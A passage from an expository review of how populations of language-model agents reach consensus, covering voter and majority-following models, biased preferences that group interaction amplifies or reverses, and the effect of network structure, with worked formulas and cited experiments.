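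No value of α makes the approximate formula fit the fastest runs. For 32 agents and three labels, it predicts that agents will reach the threshold after 61 rounds when α is 1, and later when α is smaller. Every run stopped after 30 rounds, so any 32-agent run that reached the threshold took less than half the predicted time. Correcting the constant removes this conflict only if agents react very strongly to each message. Under pure copying, 32 agents would need roughly 20 rounds on average to reach the threshold. At α = 0.5, they would need about six times as long, and most runs would stop before reaching it.

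If agents with a full memory repeated one of their ten remembered labels at random, α would be about 0.1, and consensus among 32 agents would take thousands of rounds. Models that converge within 30 rounds probably give far more weight to the latest label, or to the most common one. Favouring the latest label would be close to the voter rule. Ashery and colleagues saw Llama 3.1 do this after a single interaction, though less consistently after two. Favouring the most common label would be a different process, in which chance matters less.

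The cut-off also makes consensus time appear to rise less steeply with N than it does. Tanaka averaged only over runs that ended above the threshold, which leaves out the slowest ones, and large populations lose more runs this way. The omission could therefore hide growth steeper than N², but it could not make slower growth look like N².

By contrast, a population of two can pass its first consensus check by luck, because two agents that choose at random among three labels match a third of the time. This makes consensus look faster in the smallest populations and makes the time to consensus appear to rise more steeply with N.

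The averages are also imprecise, because each comes from five runs. If these runs vary as much as those of two-option voters, each average has a standard error of about a third of its value. That is precise enough to distinguish growth as N² from growth as N over the range from 2 to 32 agents, but it distinguishes N² less clearly from alternatives in between, such as N log N. Over this range, N² increases 256-fold and N log N about 80-fold.

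N log N growth is a serious alternative because Flint and colleagues found it in a related game where agents earned points for matching. In populations of intermediate size, the most common consensus time grew as log N in rounds, or N log N in steps. They also found that a population could favour one of two words even when its agents had no initial preference, because the model reacted differently to the two words once they appeared in its memory. Made-up labels make such a bias less likely, but an even split at the first choice does not rule it out, and five runs per size are too few to detect a moderate imbalance in which label wins.

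In all of Tanaka's runs, any agent could meet any other. The result may still largely hold on other networks if influence is mutual. Baxter, Blythe and McKane found that when each pair of linked agents influences each other equally, the mean time to consensus does not depend on the network's structure, provided that no bottleneck separates parts of it. Influence is not equal if some agents read others that never read them, or if a few agents supply most of the messages.

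## What if agents follow the majority instead of copying one peer?

A population of 1,000 agents can reach consensus in about eight rounds if they follow the majority strongly enough, compared with 693 rounds when each agent copies one peer. With weaker majority-following, the same population may never reach consensus, and a minority behaviour survives even without fixed-policy agents. *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2026) measures how strongly agents follow the majority, called the majority force β, in ten language models.

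### Two response curves

Let m be the share of agents using tabs minus the share using spaces. This margin is 1 if everyone uses tabs, 0 at an even split and −1 if everyone uses spaces. An agent's response curve P(m) gives the probability that it chooses tabs when it updates. Under the voter rule in a fully connected network, this is simply the share of tabs users:

P(m) = (1 + m)/2.

De Marzo and colleagues found that language models follow an S-shaped curve instead:

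P(m) = (1 + tanh(βm))/2.

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, rises from −1 to 1 and is steepest at zero. Agents choose at random when β = 0 and join even a slight majority almost every time when β is large. If 60% of the population uses tabs, a voter chooses tabs with probability 60%. An agent following the tanh curve chooses tabs with probability 65% at β = 1.5 and 80% at β = 3.5.

The curves also differ when everyone agrees. A voter whose peers all use tabs must choose tabs, but an agent on the tanh curve still chooses spaces with probability 1/(1 + e^(2β)), which is 4.7% at β = 1.5 and 0.09% at β = 3.5. A group of these agents can therefore leave consensus after reaching it, so consensus is no longer an absorbing state.

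In the experiments, as in the voter model, one randomly chosen agent updates at a time, but it sees the current choices of all the others. The prompt, given in the study's preprint, *Large Language Model agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024), lists "all your friends" under random names, each with an opinion. The agent is then asked which opinion it wants to support, the letter k or the letter z. It has no memory, no instruction to agree with anyone, and its own current choice is left off the list. Because models are often biased toward one label, the program swaps the two letters at random between updates. This cancels a mild bias, but it failed when the labels were "yes" and "no".

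In one set of runs, 50 agents started evenly split and had ten rounds to agree. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus reached consensus in all 20 runs, Llama 3 70B did in some, and Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo did in none. The tanh curve fitted every model except GPT-3.5 Turbo, which showed no measurable majority force and leaned slightly against small majorities.

The same curve appears in the Curie–Weiss model of a magnet, in which every atom tends to align with the average of all the others. In that model, β is the inverse of temperature, so a strong majority force corresponds to a cold magnet.

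### Three regimes

Score each tabs agent as +1 and each spaces agent as −1, so that m is the average score. A randomly chosen agent has an expected score of m before it updates and 2P(m) − 1 afterwards. Since a round has N updates and each agent contributes 1/N of the average, m changes by about 2P(m) − 1 − m per round. For the voter rule this is zero at every m, which leaves only drift. For the tanh curve it is

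tanh(βm) − m.

Near an even split, tanh(βm) is close to βm, so the change is close to (β − 1)m. If β is below 1, any lead shrinks and the population stays near an even split. If β is above 1, a small lead grows until it reaches a margin m* at which tanh(βm*) = m*.

When β = 1.5, a majority at m = 0.5 still grows, because tanh(0.75) is 0.64, which is greater than m. At m = 0.95 it shrinks, because tanh(1.425) is 0.89, which is less than m. The majority stops growing or shrinking at m* = 0.859, which leaves (1 − 0.859)/2, or about 7%, of agents in the minority. In a population of 1,000, that is about 71 agents, and usually between 50 and 90.

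Here the minority behaviour survives without any fixed-policy agent, but its members keep changing. Every agent that updates has a 7% chance of choosing the less common behaviour, whatever it chose before. A University of Konstanz press release on AlphaGalileo, *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus* (2026), says that oversized groups split into "two factions that each stick to their respective decision". Memoryless agents that cannot see their own last choice cannot form such factions.

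As β rises, the lasting minority shrinks to roughly e^(−2β) of the population. Full consensus comes within easy reach once this amounts to about one agent, that is, when N × e^(−2β) = 1, or

β = (ln N)/2.

For 1,000 agents, the threshold is 6.91/2, or about 3.5. De Marzo and colleagues get the same result by finding when m* plus one standard deviation reaches 1. Their derivation halves the variance and later drops a constant, but the two errors cancel. The transition is gradual around this threshold, and at β = 3.5 all 1,000 agents agree about 40% of the time.

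| Response | Chance of joining a 60% majority | Lasting minority in a large population | Group size at which β = (ln N)/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter rule | 60% | none, after a long drift | does not apply |
| β = 0.5 | 55% | no majority forms | does not apply |
| β = 1.5 | 65% | 7% | 20 |
| β = 2 | 69% | 2% | 55 |
| β = 3 | 77% | 0.25% | 400 |
| β = 3.5 | 80% | 0.09% | 1,100 |

Majority-following also makes the winner easier to predict. If 520 of 1,000 agents start with tabs, tabs win 52% of the time under the voter rule. When agents follow the majority with β = 3.5, tabs end up with a lasting majority about 98% of the time, because their lead grows before chance can reverse it.

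### Fast consensus and endless waiting

Starting from an even split, the number of rounds needed to reach consensus grows as log N. Chance first produces a lead of order 1/√N. This lead grows by a factor of e^(β − 1) per round, so it takes about (ln N)/[2(β − 1)] rounds to become a large majority. After that, nearly every dissenter that updates joins the majority, so the number of dissenters falls by a factor of about e per round and reaches zero after about ln N more rounds.

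For N = 1,000 and β = 3.75, the stages add up to roughly eight rounds. Ten times as many agents would need only two or three more rounds, provided β stayed above the threshold, which is 4.6 for 10,000 agents. Logarithmic growth alone does not prove that agents follow the majority, because a shared bias towards one behaviour also produces it.

Below the threshold, the population settles at m* with several dissenters, and consensus requires all of them to conform at the same time. The expected wait for this grows exponentially with N. At β = 1.5, it doubles with about every 12 agents added. A group of 20 reaches consensus often, but for 1,000 agents the wait is longer than any system will run. At β = 0, the wait doubles with each added agent, because all agents must choose the same option by chance.

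### How β varies with the model and group size

In the models De Marzo and colleagues tested, β fell as the group grew. A larger group therefore has a higher threshold and a weaker majority force, and the critical group size is the point at which β drops below the threshold. The journal abstract gives more than 1,000 agents for advanced models. The limits for individual models come from ScienceAlert's *1000 AI agents started agreeing without anyone telling them to* (2026):

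| Model | Size at which β is about 1 (preprint) | Critical size (2026) | β implied by the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 50 | about 30 | 1.7 |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 version | 150 | about 80 | 2.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, April 2024 version | above 1,000 | about 1,000, possibly more | 3.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 version | above 1,000 | above 1,000, the largest size tested | at least 3.5 |

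The lower critical sizes in the journal version are consistent with a change of criterion from β = 1, where a majority first forms, to β = (ln N)/2, where consensus becomes likely. The last column assumes this change, so it shows how β relates to group size but is not a separate measurement.

The preprint's figures for Llama 3 70B also show a weakness of the fitted curve. If β were 1 at 50 agents, an agent with unanimous peers would still disagree with them 12% of the time, and under 1% of runs would reach consensus within ten rounds, but Llama did so in some of its 20 runs. Either β was higher than 1, or the curve understates how closely the model follows a nearly unanimous group. Consensus among 1,000 agents depends on lapses that occur about once in 1,000 choices, and a curve fitted over all values of m is a poor guide to events that rare. The preprint's consensus time for GPT-4 Turbo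 at 1,000 agents also comes from a single run.

Miscounting alone does not explain why β weakens in larger groups. De Marzo and colleagues asked models for the more frequent letter in a list of 501, with shares between 40% and 60%. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which did not follow the majority, still identified it 80% of the time, slightly more often than GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o.

Across the ten models at N = 50, β had a correlation of 0.76 with scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and language understanding, and 0.49 with the length of text a model can process. Ten models are too few to say which of the two matters more, but a link with capability would explain why critical sizes differ so much. The critical size, at which consensus becomes difficult, is about e^(2β), so raising β from 2 to 3 increases it from about 55 agents to about 400.

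### Newer models and real conversations

All ten models date from 2023 or 2024, and the tendency to follow the majority may not weaken in larger groups of newer models. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026), nine models followed the same curve with an added term for bias. The researchers varied the group size from 20 to 500 for three of them, GPT-5 mini, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 32B, and β stayed level or rose slightly. Those agents chose between political positions instead of arbitrary letters, so the studies differ in task as well as in models. Still, the decline of β with group size looks like a property of particular models and prompts, and the critical sizes measured in 2024 models may not apply to current ones.

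Whether β falls depends on how much weight an agent gives each peer. On the tanh curve, the logarithm of the odds of choosing tabs is 2βm, so each of the N − 1 peers in the list shifts it by 2β/(N − 1). β stays constant only if a peer's weight is inversely proportional to the length of the list. It declines if the weight falls faster than that and rises if the weight falls more slowly. *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026) measured the same type of response curve in agents that receive messages for and against a correct claim. There too, each message weighed less as the inbox grew.

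A single β predicts opinions much less well when agents argue. El, Paeng and colleagues (2026), in *Physics of Agents*, gave 32 agents different personas or expertise, labelled their connections friendly or unfriendly, and let them exchange written reasons for eight rounds. They scored predictions of each agent's next opinion so that always predicting no change earned 50%. A rule with one strength of influence scored between 51% and 78%, depending on the model and type of question. Using separate strengths for friendly and unfriendly connections raised this to between 75% and 86%. On mathematics questions, groups switched from a wrong majority to the right answer more often than the reverse, which pure majority-following cannot explain. The better rule also scored about 80% in groups of 64 that mixed GPT-5.6-sol with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so the approach is not limited to older models.

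Small groups also move gradually between regimes, where the theory for large populations predicts a sharp change. Okawa (2026) finds this in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, which applies the same equation to debates, typically among three to ten agents. A higher sampling temperature made biased consensus less likely, which fits the comparison with a magnet, where heat weakens alignment. De Marzo and colleagues, however, saw no substantial change in the response curve between temperatures of 0.2 and 1, possibly because much of the randomness in their experiments came from shuffled names and labels rather than from sampling the answers.

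### Agreeing on a number

In *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026), groups far below these critical sizes often failed to agree, even though every agent had instructions to do so. Each agent started with a random whole number between 0 and 50. In every round, all agents simultaneously proposed a number with a justification, then voted on whether to stop. A run ended when two thirds voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. It counted as a success only if all agents then held the same number and that number was one of the starting values.

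Berdoz and colleagues ran 600 simulations without malicious agents, using the small models Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. Of these, 41.6% succeeded, and the rate fell from 46.6% with four agents to 33.3% with 16. With about 200 runs per group size, the decline is unlikely to be due to chance. Qwen3-14B succeeded in 67.4% of runs and Qwen3-8B in 15.8%. Qwen3-14B's success rate was 75.4% when the prompt did not mention that malicious agents might be present and 59.1% when it did.

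This does not contradict the finding that 1,000 agents can agree on a letter, because the tasks differ in several ways:

| | De Marzo and colleagues | Berdoz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Options | two arbitrary letters | whole numbers from 0 to 50 |
| Instruction to agree | none | explicit |
| Updates | one agent at a time | all agents at once |
| What agents see | current choices of the others | proposals, reasons and a summary of earlier rounds |
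| How a run succeeds | all choices match | all choices match a starting value, and two thirds vote to stop |

With two options, whichever option leads is the majority, so agents know which one to join. With 16 different starting numbers, there may be no majority, and agents that update simultaneously can change numbers without converging. The agents must also recognise when they have agreed. Most failures were timeouts and stalled runs, so the low success rate reflects difficulty both in choosing a common number and in ending the run.

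When Berdoz and colleagues added one to four saboteurs to eight honest agents, even one saboteur sharply reduced the success rate. The saboteurs mostly kept the group from reaching a decision and rarely led it to an invalid one. Unlike fixed-policy agents, they could change their proposals from round to round.

De Marzo told PsyPost that goals or rewards should make coordination easier than in the two-letter experiment (Dolan, *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, 2026). The number game shows that an explicit goal is not enough for coordination when the task is harder, but nobody has yet run the two-letter task with and without a goal at the same group sizes.

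## What if the agents slightly prefer one behaviour?

A small bias in individual agents can decide which behaviour a large network settles on. Suppose agents that use tabs skip 1% of their chances to copy another agent, while agents that use spaces skip none. If the network starts evenly split, tabs win 62% of the time among 100 fully connected agents and 99.3% among 1,000. The bias also cuts the mean consensus time for 1,000 agents from about 690 rounds to about 320.

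### The biased voter model

Mukhopadhyay, Mazumdar and Roy (2020) analyse this version of the voter rule in *Voter and Majority Dynamics with Biased and Stubborn Agents*. Their motivating case is people choosing between two technologies, where owners of the better one reconsider less often. When its turn comes, an agent with the favoured behaviour copies with probability q₁, and an agent with the other behaviour copies with a higher probability, q₀. In the example, q₁ is 0.99 and q₀ is 1.

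If k agents use tabs, a fall in k is r = q₁/q₀ times as likely as a rise. The share of tabs therefore grows on average, but the quantity rᵏ stays constant on average. At consensus it equals r^N if tabs have won and 1 if they have lost. If tabs win with probability P, then rᵏ = P × r^N + (1 − P), so

P = (1 − rᵏ)/(1 − r^N).

In a large population, the chance that tabs wins depends almost entirely on the number of agents that start with it, rather than on their share. With a 1% bias, tabs wins about 1% of the time if one agent starts with it and 99% of the time if 460 do, whether the population is 1,000 or a million. *Bounds on the Voter Model in Dynamic Networks* (2016) reaches a similar conclusion for networks that change over time: the preferred behaviour needs a starting group of at least order log N to win reliably, and a smaller group may vanish.

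For the time, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues show that the share x of the favoured behaviour in a large population follows

dx/dt = (q₀ − q₁)x(1 − x).

This is logistic growth. It is fastest at an even split and slows as few dissenters remain. They estimate consensus time as the time until less than one dissenter is left, which is

[ln(N − 1) − ln(x/(1 − x))]/(q₀ − q₁) rounds.

They also prove that the mean time to consensus grows as log N. With q₀ = 1 and q₁ = 0.5, the formula gives 13.8 rounds for 1,000 agents starting from an even split, and their simulations at this bias match the formula well. The formula is much less accurate for weak biases. With q₁ = 0.99 it gives 691 rounds, about the same as with no bias, but solving the random walk directly gives 317. The difference arises because the formula leaves out chance, which removes the last hundred or so dissenters faster than a 1% bias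 would.

| Agents | Chance that tabs win from an even split, 1% bias | Mean rounds, 1% bias | Mean rounds, no bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 62% | 68 | 69 |
| 1,000 | 99.3% | 317 | 693 |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | about 520 | 6,930 |
| 100,000 | almost 100% | about 750 | 69,300 |

As the network grows, the bias affects which behaviour wins before it affects how long consensus takes. With 100 agents, tabs already have a clear advantage, but consensus takes as long as it does under pure copying.

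A different kind of bias removes the risk that the favoured behaviour dies out early. In *Biased Opinion Dynamics* (2020), an updating agent adopts the favoured behaviour outright with a small probability, the bias, and otherwise copies a neighbour. The favoured behaviour then wins from any starting state on any network, within order (log N)/bias rounds. This is because each update that a backward-moving marker traces may be an outright adoption, which doesn't depend on the starting state. At a bias of 1%, each update has a 1% chance of being one, so after 700 rounds fewer than one agent in 1,000 still has a behaviour copied from the starting state.

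Not all agents have to share the bias. According to *Biased-voter model* (2022), consensus time in large populations grows as log N divided by the product of the bias's strength and the fraction of agents that have it. If only one agent in ten is biased, consensus takes about ten times as long as if all are.

### Where chance gives way to bias

Tanaka adds a bias to the model of sampled messages by tilting what the speaker says. With two labels, the tilt multiplies the odds of the favoured label by e^h. At h = 0.01, a speaker that is evenly undecided says the favoured label 50.25% of the time. From an even split, the favoured label wins with probability of about

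1/(1 + exp(−mNh/α)),

where m is the number of labels per message and α is the adaptation rate. The exponent compares the steady push of the bias with the random push of sampling. More agents and longer messages average out the randomness, while a larger α strengthens it. Chance gives way to bias at around N = α/(mh).

With h = 0.01, α = 0.2 and m = 1, this crossover is at 20 agents. The favoured label wins 60% of the time with 8 agents, 73% with 20 and more than 99.99% with 200.

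Like the timing law, the formula assumes that agents stay similar to one another. When N is large, including their differences multiplies the exponent by 1 − α. For α = 0.2 this correction is small and moves the crossover from 20 agents to 25. Under pure copying, where α = 1, the bias disappears because an agent that is certain of a label says it regardless of the tilt. The strength of a bias therefore depends on where it enters the process. A tilted choice of words affects agents only while they are undecided, whereas skipping updates biases even those that copy perfectly.

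Tanaka tested the crossover with GPT-4o agents that chose between "Dog" and "Cat" for the same object. With 8 agents, the winner varied from run to run, but with 800, "Cat" won consistently. This change with network size is in the direction the formula predicts, but checking the formula's exact shape would require separate measurements of h and α.

A test with few agents can easily miss a slight preference. If "Cat" wins 99% of the time at N = 800, the formula implies that it wins only 51% of the time at N = 8. Distinguishing 51% from an even chance would take thousands of runs.

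### Preferences that interaction amplifies, creates or reverses

In Tanaka's model, the group always leans the same way as its members, but Flint and colleagues found that this is not always true of groups of language-model agents. They used the extracted policies and five-interaction memory described earlier, with GPT-4o, Phi-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen's QwQ-32B. The agents chose between two words in each of eleven pairs. The researchers selected these pairs because language models were known to treat the two words unequally.

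An agent's individual preference is the word it favours when its memory is empty. The group's preference is the word that wins more often over many runs. With 24 agents and 1,000 runs per combination, Flint and colleagues saw three departures from individual preferences:

- Interaction amplified a preference. Agents that leaned towards "Mexican" over "American" settled on "Mexican" more often than their first choices would suggest.
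- Interaction created a preference. Agents with no initial preference between "White" and "African" settled more often on "African".
- Interaction reversed a preference. Llama agents initially favoured "straight" over "gay", but groups of six or more favoured "gay".

The classical naming game with a fixed bias added produces only amplification. The other two effects arise because a language model's preference changes with its memory.

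Which word a population settles on also depends on the model. For "her" and "his", individual agents of all four models behaved almost identically, yet Qwen and Phi populations settled on "her" and GPT and Llama populations on "his". Testing a single agent with an empty memory is therefore a poor way to predict the group's choice. The strength of the group's preference varied too. For each word pair, Llama populations almost always settled on the same word, while GPT-4o populations of 24 had only mild preferences.

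*Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* (2026) reports a related effect in discussions. Agents usually reached consensus, but the position they agreed on depended on the subject and the model's biases.

### Larger groups make the winner certain

In every combination of model and word pair that Flint and colleagues tested, larger groups favoured one word more strongly. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", "African" won 59.9% of runs with 3 agents, 72.0% with 10, 98.1% with 100 and practically all with 1,000. Above a certain group size, every run that reached consensus ended on the same word. That size was 2 agents for Llama with "short" and "tall", and about 10,000 for Qwen with "Black" and "White".

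The change is more gradual than Tanaka's formula predicts. Fitted to the result for 10 agents, the formula gives 57% for 3 agents and 99.99% for 100. The observed figure for 100 agents is 98.1%, so the weaker word wins far more often than predicted, and with 100,000 runs per size the gap is too large to be chance. One likely reason is that these agents earn points for matching, which reinforces any early lead. The winner then depends mostly on whether the bias outweighs the initial random imbalance, which shrinks as 1/√N. A curve based on this idea, also fitted to the result for 10 agents, is closer to the observed results, giving 62% for 3 agents and 97% for 100.

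Small populations reach consensus within a few rounds, because whichever behaviour takes an early lead soon fills most agents' memories. At intermediate sizes, the most common consensus time grows as log N, and some runs last much longer. Above the threshold, the most common time stops growing with N, and the spread narrows until nearly all runs take about the same time.

This levelling off is consistent with the biased voter model, in which the time to consensus grows as log N. That time is measured until the last dissenter switches, whereas Flint and colleagues stop a run once 98% of recent interactions match. A growing majority takes the same time to reach a fixed share in any large population, and only converting the last few dissenters takes longer in larger ones.

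Changing the temperature, the memory length or the payoffs left the main effects in place. When agents could add short written justifications, interaction still created preferences, and these still strengthened with network size. Whether interaction also reverses preferences in this setting needs further testing.

### Why some populations never settle

Large Llama populations did not always reach consensus. For the word pairs "less"/"more" and "old"/"young", the share of runs that reached consensus within the 1,000-round limit fell as the population grew. In the runs that did not, both words remained in use even though any agent could meet any other and none had a fixed policy.

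Flint and colleagues explain this with equations for an infinite population, in which chance averages out. Let xₖ be the share of agents in memory state k. Then

dxₖ/dt = −xₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢxⱼPₖ(i, j),

where Pₖ(i, j) is the probability that an agent in state i moves to state k after meeting an agent in state j. The first term counts agents that leave state k, and the second counts those that enter it.

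To test whether consensus on a word is stable, they alter the memories of a tiny share of agents and calculate whether the disturbance grows. Near consensus, the disturbance changes as e^(λt), where λ is the largest eigenvalue of the simplified equations. The population returns to consensus if λ is negative and moves away if λ is positive.

The condition for a rare word to spread is similar to that for an epidemic. An agent that has just heard the word keeps it in memory for at least five interactions. The word spreads if the agent passes it on to more than one partner, on average, before forgetting it, and dies out otherwise.

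For "less" and "more" in Llama, the eigenvalue λ is about 0.2 at both consensus states. Each word spreads when it is rare, so neither tends to eliminate the other. For "old" and "young", one consensus is unstable and the other has an eigenvalue of almost zero, so the population has almost no tendency to move towards it. Small populations can still reach consensus by chance, but this becomes less likely as N grows.

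These cases are rare. The Flint and colleagues preprint lists eigenvalues for all 44 combinations of model and word pair:

| Stability of the two consensus states | Combinations | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Both stable | 32 | all pairs for GPT-4o and Phi-4, eight for Qwen, two for Llama |
| One stable, one unstable | 8 | six for Llama, two for Qwen |
| At least one eigenvalue practically zero | 3 | two for Llama, one for Qwen |
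| Both unstable | 1 | Llama, "less" and "more" |

When both states are stable, the starting point determines which word the population adopts. These simulations all began with empty memories, so large populations of a given model always reached the same result. A large population that already agreed on the weaker word would keep it.

### When the disfavoured behaviour holds on

The outcome also depends on the starting shares when agents follow the majority. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues study a rule in which each biased agent samples two others and adopts the majority view among the three. If agents with the favoured behaviour update half as often as the rest, that behaviour wins in a large population only if it starts with more than a third of the agents. Below a third it almost always loses, even though it would almost always win under the biased voter rule.

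De Marzo and colleagues measured this conflict between bias and majority in their nine-model study, using 100 pairs of opinions. They added a bias h to the response curve from the previous section:

P(m) = (1 + tanh[β(m + h)])/2.

As before, m is the margin between the two behaviours. At m = −h, the bias and the majority cancel out, and the agent is equally likely to choose either behaviour. With β = 2 and h = 0.2, an agent chooses the favoured behaviour 69% of the time at an even split. But if more than about 72% of a large population starts with the other behaviour, most agents stay with it, and only about 6% are on the favoured behaviour at any moment. The population can get stuck this way only if β is above 1 and h is below a limit, which is 0.14 at β = 1.5, 0.27 at β = 2 and 0.43 at β = 3. Agents that follow the majority more strongly can therefore stay stuck against a stronger bias.

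In one experiment, 50 Gemma 3 27B agents chose between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification". When they started evenly split, they consistently moved to self-identification. When 70% started with biological sex classification, some runs stayed with it and others switched. When 90% started with it, practically all runs stayed. When the choice was between "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels", the agents moved to renewable energy from every starting split.

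The fitted values of β and h put more than 60% of Gemma's opinion pairs in the region where a population can become trapped, compared with about 60% for Gemini and 30% for ChatGPT. De Marzo and colleagues tested the boundary of that region by running 20 random pairs per model, with 95% of agents starting on the disfavoured side. The calculated boundary separated the populations that stayed on that side from those that switched to the favoured opinion.

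### Populations that mix models

A population can also favour a behaviour because some agents yield less than others, even if no agent prefers it for its own sake. Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is the Influencer?*, mixed three models from the same family in groups of 24 agents, eight per model. They filled each agent's 20 memory slots with a meaningless label assigned to its model, then let the agents play a naming game without rewards. The strongest model's label won most often in all seven families tested, and it won 78% of runs in the Gemma 4 family. When three models of similar size from different families played, their labels won 39%, 36% and 25% of runs, which is much closer to equal chances.

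Minegishi and colleagues attribute the advantage to how consistently a model follows its own memory. Stronger models repeat the most common label in their memory more often than its share of that memory, so a few contrary messages change their output less. A fixed-policy agent is the extreme case because messages never change its output. The researchers' measure of this consistency increases with model size, but they estimated it from the same runs it explains, so it cannot yet predict the winner.

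The number of interactions to consensus grew roughly as N to the power 1.3 or 1.4. Between 3 and 24 agents it rose 14- to 19-fold, compared with 64-fold for N² growth under pure drift. A bias would produce slower growth, but the full memories may account for part of it. Replacing 20 old labels takes about 20 rounds at any population size, and this fixed delay makes the total rise less steeply with N.

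### What population size predicts

Population size alone does not predict which behaviour wins or how many rounds it takes. If the strength of the bias is also known, population size predicts how much chance matters. Well below the crossover, the winner is nearly random. Well above it, the starting state and the agents' response to each possible memory determine both the winner and the time, unless the population stays mixed. Under pure copying, adding agents makes neither the winner nor the time more certain.

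Extrapolating from a small group is therefore risky, even when its result is clear. Groups of fewer than six Llama agents favour "straight" over "gay", while larger groups favour "gay".

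## Does the network between AI agents matter?

The network between AI agents has a large effect on how fast they agree, but usually little effect on what they agree on. This distinction resolves most of the apparent contradiction between two papers from October 2026. Passaro and colleagues found that sparse networks made consensus up to twelve times slower and sometimes changed which option won. Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, found that connectivity explained almost none of the variation in simulated agents' final beliefs.

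### Naming-game agents on four networks

Passaro and colleagues placed the extracted policies of GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, QwQ-32B and Phi-4 on four kinds of network, with 1,000 to 100,000 agents and up to 100,000 rounds per run. One network was fully connected, and in another every agent had exactly four random neighbours. In the other two, every agent had at least four neighbours. One of these had hubs with up to 100 neighbours (in populations of 10,000), and the other had almost none.

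For GPT-4o, QwQ and Phi-4, fully connected populations agreed fastest, followed by the network with hubs, the one with almost no hubs, and the one with four neighbours per agent. With 10,000 QwQ agents, consensus took 1.3 to 12.2 times as long with four neighbours each as with full connection, depending on the word pair. It took at most 1.8 times as long with 16 neighbours, and at most 5% longer with 256. Sparse links slow pure copying much less. Under the voter rule, consensus takes 1.5 times as long with four random neighbours and 1.07 times as long with 16.

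This ranking doesn't show that hubs speed up agreement, because the network with hubs also had about twice as many links as the one with four neighbours per agent. The hubs settled slightly earlier than other agents. They typically reached a given rate of successful matches in two thirds of the rounds that agents with few links needed, but took part in about eight times as many interactions in doing so.

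The network rarely changed which word won. In 42 combinations of model and word pair, every run reached consensus, and in 40 of these the same word won most runs on every network. Both exceptions involved GPT-4o. Fully connected populations of 10,000 always settled on "she" over "he", but "he" won 95% of runs when each agent had four neighbours. "Tall" won at least 99.5% of fully connected runs, but "short" won at least 94.5% of runs with four neighbours per agent. Both reversals became stronger as the population grew, so they are not chance effects of small populations.

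### Keeping the same neighbours

Large, fully connected Llama populations that choose between "young" and "old" never agree, as Flint and colleagues had found. Sparse networks with few or no hubs solved this problem completely:

| Network | Neighbours per agent (N = 10,000) | Runs that agreed on "young" or "old" | Median rounds, from 1,000 to 100,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 9,999 | none | no consensus |
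| With hubs | 8.6 on average | 7% at N = 1,000, none in larger populations | 594 at N = 1,000 |
| Almost no hubs | 4.8 on average | all | 108 to 267 |
| Four neighbours each | 4 | all | 64 to 79 |

For "less" and "more", sparse links helped agents reach consensus only in small populations. With 200 agents, they cut the mean consensus time from 188,700 rounds to 87. With 5,000 agents or more, no run reached consensus on any network. According to Passaro and colleagues, researchers have not observed sparse links helping human groups reach consensus in this way, or changing which option wins.

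Unlike agents in a fully connected population, agents in a sparse network have few neighbours and keep meeting the same ones. To separate these two effects, Passaro and colleagues redrew all the links at random before every interaction, while keeping each agent's number of links unchanged. If every agent has four links and the links change constantly, any two agents are equally likely to meet, so the population behaves exactly like a fully connected one. With links redrawn this way, runs with "young" and "old" never reached consensus on either sparse network, at any population size. The consensus this pair reaches on fixed sparse networks therefore depends on agents keeping the same neighbours, not just on having few of them.

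The same reasoning applies to the two GPT-4o reversals on the network with four neighbours per agent. Reshuffling would turn that network into a fully connected population, where the other word wins, so the reversals must also come from repeated contact. The word that loses in a fully connected population may win on this network because a rare word spreads less easily when its carrier keeps meeting the same four agents, including the one it got the word from. In a fully connected population, the carrier nearly always meets someone new.

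Agents usually reach agreement more slowly when they keep the same neighbours. On the network with hubs, reshuffling neighbours made consensus 14% faster in the median case and 45% faster in the ten slowest combinations. Neighbours who meet repeatedly can settle on a word that conflicts with the rest of the population, and these local agreements take time to overturn.

Llama again behaved differently from the other models. For three of its word pairs, the network had no measurable effect on speed. For three others the order was reversed, with the sparsest network fastest. In two more, full connection was fastest but the other networks did not differ clearly. Llama also had the most unstable consensus states in Flint and colleagues' calculations, which may partly explain the difference. Sparse networks were slower for three of the four models tested, but this cannot be assumed for a new model.

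### How one agent revises a probability

Dhayalkar studied beliefs instead of words. Eight open models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters estimated how likely each of 45 claims was to be true, from 0% to 99%. The claims included facts, common myths and open questions. Dhayalkar chose a first answer, such as 20%, and put it in the chat history as if the model had given it. The next message reported a peer's estimate, such as 80%, and asked the model to answer again. Dhayalkar combined seven first answers, seven peer estimates and four wordings, and added tests without a peer, for a total of 73,080 measurements across all models and claims. Dhayalkar calculated each answer from the model's probabilities for the possible digits, so there was no sampling noise.

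The effect of the peer can be written as a weight:

w = (new answer − first answer) / (peer's estimate − first answer).

For an agent that said 20% and then heard 80%, possible results are:

| New answer | Weight w | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.17 | moved away from the peer |
| 20% | 0 | ignored the peer |
| 50% | 0.5 | met the peer halfway |
| 80% | 1 | adopted the peer's estimate |
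| 90% | 1.17 | overshot the peer's estimate |

In DeGroot's averaging theory, an agent's new answer is (1 − w) times its first answer plus w times the peer's estimate, where w must be between 0 and 1 so that neither multiplier is negative. Moving away from the peer's estimate makes w negative, and overshooting it makes 1 − w negative, so averaging can't represent either. Dhayalkar, however, treats overshooting as a milder problem that different parameters could fix. The usual repair, in which agents ignore opinions too far from their own, doesn't help because they still average the rest.

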